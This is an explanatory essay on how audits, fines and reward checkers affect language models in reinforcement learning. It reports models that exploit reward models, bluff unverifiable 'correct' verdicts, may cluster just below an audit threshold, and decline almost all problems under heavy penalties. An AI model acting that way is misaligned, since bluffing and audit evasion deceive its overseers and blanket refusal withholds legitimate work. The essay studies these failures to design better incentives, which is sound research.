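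Rare fines probably did worse because they make training erratic. Each step uses 512 answers. At the 2% rate, the developer audits about ten of them, and early in training only about one of the ten exceeds the tolerance. At the 20% rate, about ten audited answers exceed it. An answer half a unit over the tolerance is fined 25 at the 2% rate and 2.5 at the 20% rate. The training algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the average for the other seven answers to the same prompt. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does, so the advantages aren't capped. The lowest advantage was −28.7 at the 2% rate, −7.5 at the 20% rate and −1.3 without audits. A fine of 25 also raises the advantages of the other seven answers by about 3.6 each, whether they are good or bad.

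The rare fines halved the share of the gain that was rent. They discouraged the model from exploiting the reward model, but the judges saw almost no improvement in its answers.

The experiment held the expected fine constant, but the expected penalty rose somewhat with the audit rate because an audited answer also loses its rent. If the tolerance were 0.5, an answer with a rent of 1.5 would lose 1.03 on average at the 2% rate and 1.30 at the 20% rate. To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues ran a control in which audits replaced the score but carried no fine. At the 5% rate, the control raised the win rate by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points with the fine, so the fine explains most of the gain at that rate. They didn't run the control at 20%, where audits replace the score four times as often, so the better scores from audits could explain the small further gain there.

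Targeted audits checked an answer whenever the reward model's score exceeded that of a similar reward model from another family by a set margin. The researchers set the margin to audit 5% of answers, but the two reward models disagreed more as training went on, and the rate rose to 8.2%. Targeting gained 0.26 points per thousand audits, about the same as random audits at 5%. Targeting made a much larger difference in the LeetCode experiments, where Li and colleagues chose the audits that would change the update most, whereas here the audits went to the most suspicious answers.

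A model could also learn to avoid audits by staying just below a fixed threshold. Economists look for this in tax records by counting how many people report incomes just below the point where the tax rate rises. Wang and colleagues found 3.7% more answers just below the audit threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits. This is weak evidence, because the interval for the difference, −0.2% to 7.6%, includes zero. The audit rate also rose, which shows that the model didn't evade audits on a large scale.

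### Paying for an answer that nobody can check

A fine can't deter a false answer that no audit can expose. Tests can reveal a bug in a program but can't prove that it has none. In *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a model judges whether a program is correct or buggy. If it says "correct", it earns b, and nobody checks. If it says "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it earns r only if a checker confirms the failure. A model that calls a buggy program "correct" is bluffing, and it always earns b.

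Let p be the probability that the checker accepts the model's evidence. This p is a success rate and not an audit rate, since the checker examines every piece of evidence. Suppose the model gives n answers about a buggy program, of which k are bluffs and the rest are honest attempts to show the bug. The average reward is then about (kb + (n − k)pr)/n. Subtracting this from the average reward for each kind of answer gives the advantages:

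bluff: (n − k)(b − pr)/n

attempt: k(pr − b)/n.

The two always have opposite signs. Whatever the mix of answers, training favors honesty on average if pr exceeds b, so the threshold is

**pr/b = 1.**

If b is 0.6 and the checker accepts 77% of attempts, r must be more than about 0.78. Because the penalty for a bluff is zero, the honesty condition holds only if the developer rewards honest work enough to remove the gain from bluffing, b − pr.

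Bottman and Oblomkov use GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. They calculate that dividing would lower the threshold on their main task to a pr/b of about 0.77, the point where r equals b. When every attempt in a group succeeds, the rewards differ only by r − b, and the division turns even a small difference into a large push toward honesty. They haven't tested this prediction in training.

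The same comparison shows how a severe penalty can deter correct answers. In another of their experiments, a model solving school math problems receives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If it is right with probability p, answering has an expected reward of p − (1 − p)λ, which is better than abstaining only if λ is below p/(1 − p). The model was about 70% accurate before training, which puts the limit at 2.34. With a penalty 20% below the limit, it declined to answer 3% of new problems after training. With a penalty four times the limit, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight tries before training.

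### A checker and a lottery with the same average pay

The main experiments used logic puzzles. A model with 3 billion parameters receives some facts and rules and must answer whether a statement follows from them. If it answers no, it must list everything that does follow, and a program checks the list. If it answers yes, it earns at least b even without a valid proof. The bluff is therefore to answer yes when the statement doesn't follow.

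For comparison, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery. An honest verdict on an underivable statement still earned r, but with a fixed probability of 77%, the model's original success rate. The average reward was initially the same as with the checker, but better evidence no longer increased it. The table shows how many underivable statements the model identified at the end of each run. Before reinforcement learning, it identified 99%.

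| pr/b at the start | With the checker | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% in every run | 0% |
| 0.93 | 76%, 35% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 85%, 68%, 78%, 83% | 0%, 1%, 0%, 0% |
| 1.07 | 94%, 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

Just below the threshold, the checker could still lead to honesty but the lottery couldn't. A checker rewards only valid evidence, so the model gets better at producing it. In the runs at 0.95, which lasted 160 steps instead of the 100 used for the others, the success rate on new puzzles rose from 77% to about 87%, raising pr/b above 1. Almost all of this kind of rise came from improvement, and only about one point in twelve came from the model giving up on puzzles it found hard.

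The race in the title is between the model's improvement and the disappearance of its honest attempts. Below the threshold, each update makes these attempts rarer, and the model can improve only while it still makes some. At 0.80, the attempts disappeared first. At 0.93, one run recovered, while the other was only 35% honest when it ended.

Bottman and Oblomkov conducted three checker runs and three lottery runs at a ratio of 0.92 on harder puzzles, with an initial success rate of 66%. In predictions recorded beforehand, they gave each checker run a 4% to 13% chance of ending at least 60% honest and expected every lottery run to collapse. The checker runs ended between 20% and 47% honest, and the lottery runs ended at or near zero.

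Across two puzzle difficulties, two programming models and the math task, every run that started above 1 ended with at least 20% honesty. The threshold is less exact for runs that started below 1, because a model that improves during training can cross it.

### Why honesty can fall before it rises

The comparison between b and pr covers only buggy programs. A training set also contains correct programs, for which training rewards the verdict "correct". An update that makes the model more likely to give that verdict on one program also makes it more likely to do so on others, including buggy ones.

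Let h be the probability that the model calls a program buggy, and give each program a weight of h(1 − h). This is largest when the model is undecided and zero when it always gives the same verdict. Let W₁ be the total weight of the buggy programs, W₂ that of the correct ones, and c the average loss from calling a correct program buggy. Finally, let s measure how strongly an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program. An average update makes the model more honest about buggy programs if

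W₁(pr − b) > sW₂c, or **pr/b > 1 + sW₂c/(W₁b).**

Here p also gives more weight to programs on which the model is undecided. For the two programming models, Bottman and Oblomkov estimated that pr/b had to be about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the start. Once the model reliably recognizes correct programs, W₂ shrinks and the required ratio falls toward 1. A run that starts with pr/b between 1 and 2.1 should therefore become less honest at first and then recover, if enough attempts survive.

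That is roughly what happened. At a ratio of 1.25, a 3-billion-parameter programming model called 66% of buggy programs buggy at first, 0% after 30 steps and 39% after 100. When the researchers removed the correct programs from training, the share was 92% after ten steps. But "correct" was then never the right answer in training, and by step 30 the model called every program buggy.

### Paying too much for finding faults

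The spillover also works in the other direction. If the reward for finding bugs is very high, updates on buggy programs push the model toward calling correct programs buggy too. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from measurements made before training that this effect would begin to outweigh the opposing effect of updates on correct programs at a ratio of about 2.2. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder, the programming model just described, and for Phi-3.5, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

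| pr/b | Qwen: buggy programs called buggy | Qwen: correct programs called correct | Phi: buggy programs called buggy | Phi: correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models found many more bugs but called about half of the correct programs buggy. Training never rewarded a false accusation in this experiment, so the cause was spillover. The test set has equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, so Qwen's overall accuracy was about 77% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3, compared with 73% before training. Each figure comes from a single run. The spillover was slight on the logic puzzles, where a wrong verdict on a derivable statement was penalized more heavily.

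### Starting generously

A developer who wants to reward honest verdicts less than the threshold requires could start with a large reward under the checker, so that honesty survives while the success rate rises, and then cut the reward once the success rate is high enough to satisfy pr/b > 1.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained the first puzzle model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which raised its success rate to 87%. They then lowered the reward, which brought the ratio to 1.06. At the original success rate, the same reward would have given a ratio of 0.95. The model stayed 89% to 99% honest for another 100 steps, whereas models trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 6% and 48% honest before recovering.

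The benefit was larger on the harder puzzles. Three runs that started with a higher reward before switching to a reduced one never fell below 67% honesty and ended at 78% to 82%. Three runs that had the reduced reward from the start ended at 20% to 47%. The higher-reward phase added 200 training steps, so the two groups didn't receive the same total amount of training.

When a lottery replaced the checker during the generous phase of the easier task, the success rate stayed at 76%. After the cut, with a checker in place, honesty fell to 29% and then recovered to 83%. The model needed the early checks to improve during the generous phase, but in this one run it later recovered without having had them.

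### Training the auditor too

In both of these studies, a program decides when to check. Agarwal and colleagues instead train a second model to do the auditing, which brings back the inspection game. Their solver can gain g from a false answer and loses S if the auditor catches it. Their auditor earns R for catching a false answer, pays c for each audit and loses k if the answer was honest. In equilibrium,

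**audit rate = g/S and share of false answers = (c + k)/(R + k).**

If g is 0.5, S is 2, R is 1, c is 0.1 and k is 0.2, the auditor checks 25% of answers, and 25% of answers are false. As with the benefit office whose fines went to the treasury, a larger S would lower the audit rate but not the share of false answers.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that two models in training generally won't settle at this equilibrium. They therefore change the rewards during training. In their main experiment, the solver and the auditor are copies of a 7-billion-parameter programming model. The solver writes a program or declines. The auditor stays silent or writes a test that should fail if the program is wrong. After each of 80 rounds, a controller chooses among eight sets of rewards, favoring those that have recently led to good results on separate problems.

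The researchers call a wrong program a coding hallucination. The table shows wrong programs as a share of all responses to new problems, with declined problems included in the total.

| Training method | Wrong programs after training |
|---|---|
| Solver only | 62.2% |
| Both models, rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Both models, fixed graded rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, changing rewards | 28.6% |

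The share before training was 61.9%. The solver improved partly by declining more often, but it declined selectively. When the researchers forced it to answer every problem, it failed on 86% of those it would have declined, compared with 58% of all problems. On a separate set of 400 programming problems, its share of wrong programs was 56.8%, compared with 84% with rewards of 0 or 1, but it also solved fewer problems overall.

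These results come from one run per method. They also don't show which rewards work best, because the controller's final estimates for the eight sets of rewards were nearly identical. The benefit may come simply from changing the rewards, and a run that switched among the sets at random could test this.

When the researchers trained the solver alone, with a reward of 0.1 for declining and 1 for a correct program, it declined 97.5% of new problems. Attempting a problem has a higher average reward than declining if more than one attempt in ten succeeds. But when every attempt at a problem fails, declining gets the highest reward in the group. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a reward of 0.1 then produces as large an advantage as a reward of 1 would. The tendency to decline the hardest problems may have spread to the others, as verdicts did in the bug-finding experiments.

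With the fixed graded rewards, the auditor was silent 99.7% of the time by round 46. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to rewards that made audits unattractive once correct programs became common, as the inspection game would suggest. But about 60% of programs for new problems were still wrong at the end, so the auditor had many errors left to find.

The reward for silence is another possible explanation. The auditor earned 1 for a catch and lost 2 for an invalid test, but was not penalized for staying silent about a wrong program. Even if every valid test caught a bug, an auditor whose tests were invalid more than a third of the time would do better to stay silent. In the inspection game, the auditor starts checking again when lies become common, but a model that always stays silent may not. GRPO learns by comparing the rewards of responses in a group, and identical responses leave it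 no differences to learn from.

Agarwal and colleagues propose having a more reliable judge check a random share of the answers the auditor doesn't flag. Both the solver and the auditor could then lose reward for an error the auditor missed. This resembles the independent repeat measurements that kept pollution auditors honest in Gujarat.

### Responding to updates and anticipating audits

The officials in Java stole less because they had heard that auditors would come. The models in these training experiments received no warning of audits. Audits changed their rewards, and training on those rewards changed their parameters and therefore their behavior. Agarwal and colleagues accordingly call a model "incentivized" to do something only if training makes the behavior more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

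The difference matters most when audits are rare. A credible threat can deter a person without being carried out, but a model in training can't learn from a penalty that never happens. Suppose 1% of answers are hacks and the developer audits 1% of the 512 answers in each step. The audits then catch a hack about once every 20 steps. Raising the penalty makes that update larger but doesn't provide more examples.

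Frequent checks therefore have an advantage in training for different reasons than they do among people. They make the training signal less noisy, which a developer could also do by using more answers in each update. Training doesn't discount the penalty the way an offender discounts a long prison sentence, and it involves no aversion to risk.

Timing can help tell the two effects apart. A claimant who understood the rules would respond as soon as the reward for honesty fell. When Bottman and Oblomkov cut the reward after the generous phase, the model didn't bluff in the first ten steps. As the updates accumulated, bluffs rose to about 8% of its answers on underivable training puzzles, then fell back to about 2%. The clustering of answers just below the audit threshold in the first experiment doesn't require foresight either, because training penalizes only answers above the threshold.

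A model may bluff even though it can still tell true from false. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the puzzle model's internal activity before reinforcement learning, to detect whether a statement followed from the rules. In models that had collapsed into bluffing on the easier puzzles, the same classifier still ranked a derivable statement above an underivable one at least 92% of the time. These models still contained the information but no longer used it in their answers. This doesn't show that they weighed the payoffs before each bluff.

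All the trained models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and they gave single answers instead of working through long tasks. The advantages are calculated the same way at any model size, so if a bluff earns more reward on average than honest work, the same algorithm will push a larger model toward bluffing too. But the speed of improvement and the amount of spillover vary with the model, so the exact ratios may not hold for other models. In the first experiment, the "better" score also came from other reward models, which make errors of their own.

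A larger model might also work out from its prompt whether an audit is likely. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) comes closer to testing this foresight, because its simulation involves no training. One copy of GPT-4.1 plays a trader who reports the risks of a proposed trade, and another plays a risk manager who audits 30% of proposals. The trader gains V from an approved trade and loses L if an audit exposes a false report. If we ignore the small cost of writing the report, honesty requires a detection rate of at least V/(V + L).

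With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, the required audit rate is 33%, and with a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, it is 67%. Both are above the actual rate, so the trader should have gained on average by lying. Yet only 0.2% and 0.4% of approved trades broke the rules, and the share stayed below 1% in a version without audits. Bańka and Chudziak attribute the low rates to the threat of audits, but these figures suggest that the trader was mostly honest regardless, or that the risk manager's other rules screened out bad trades. A clearer test would start with a model that lies when it expects no audit and change only the audit rate stated in its prompt.
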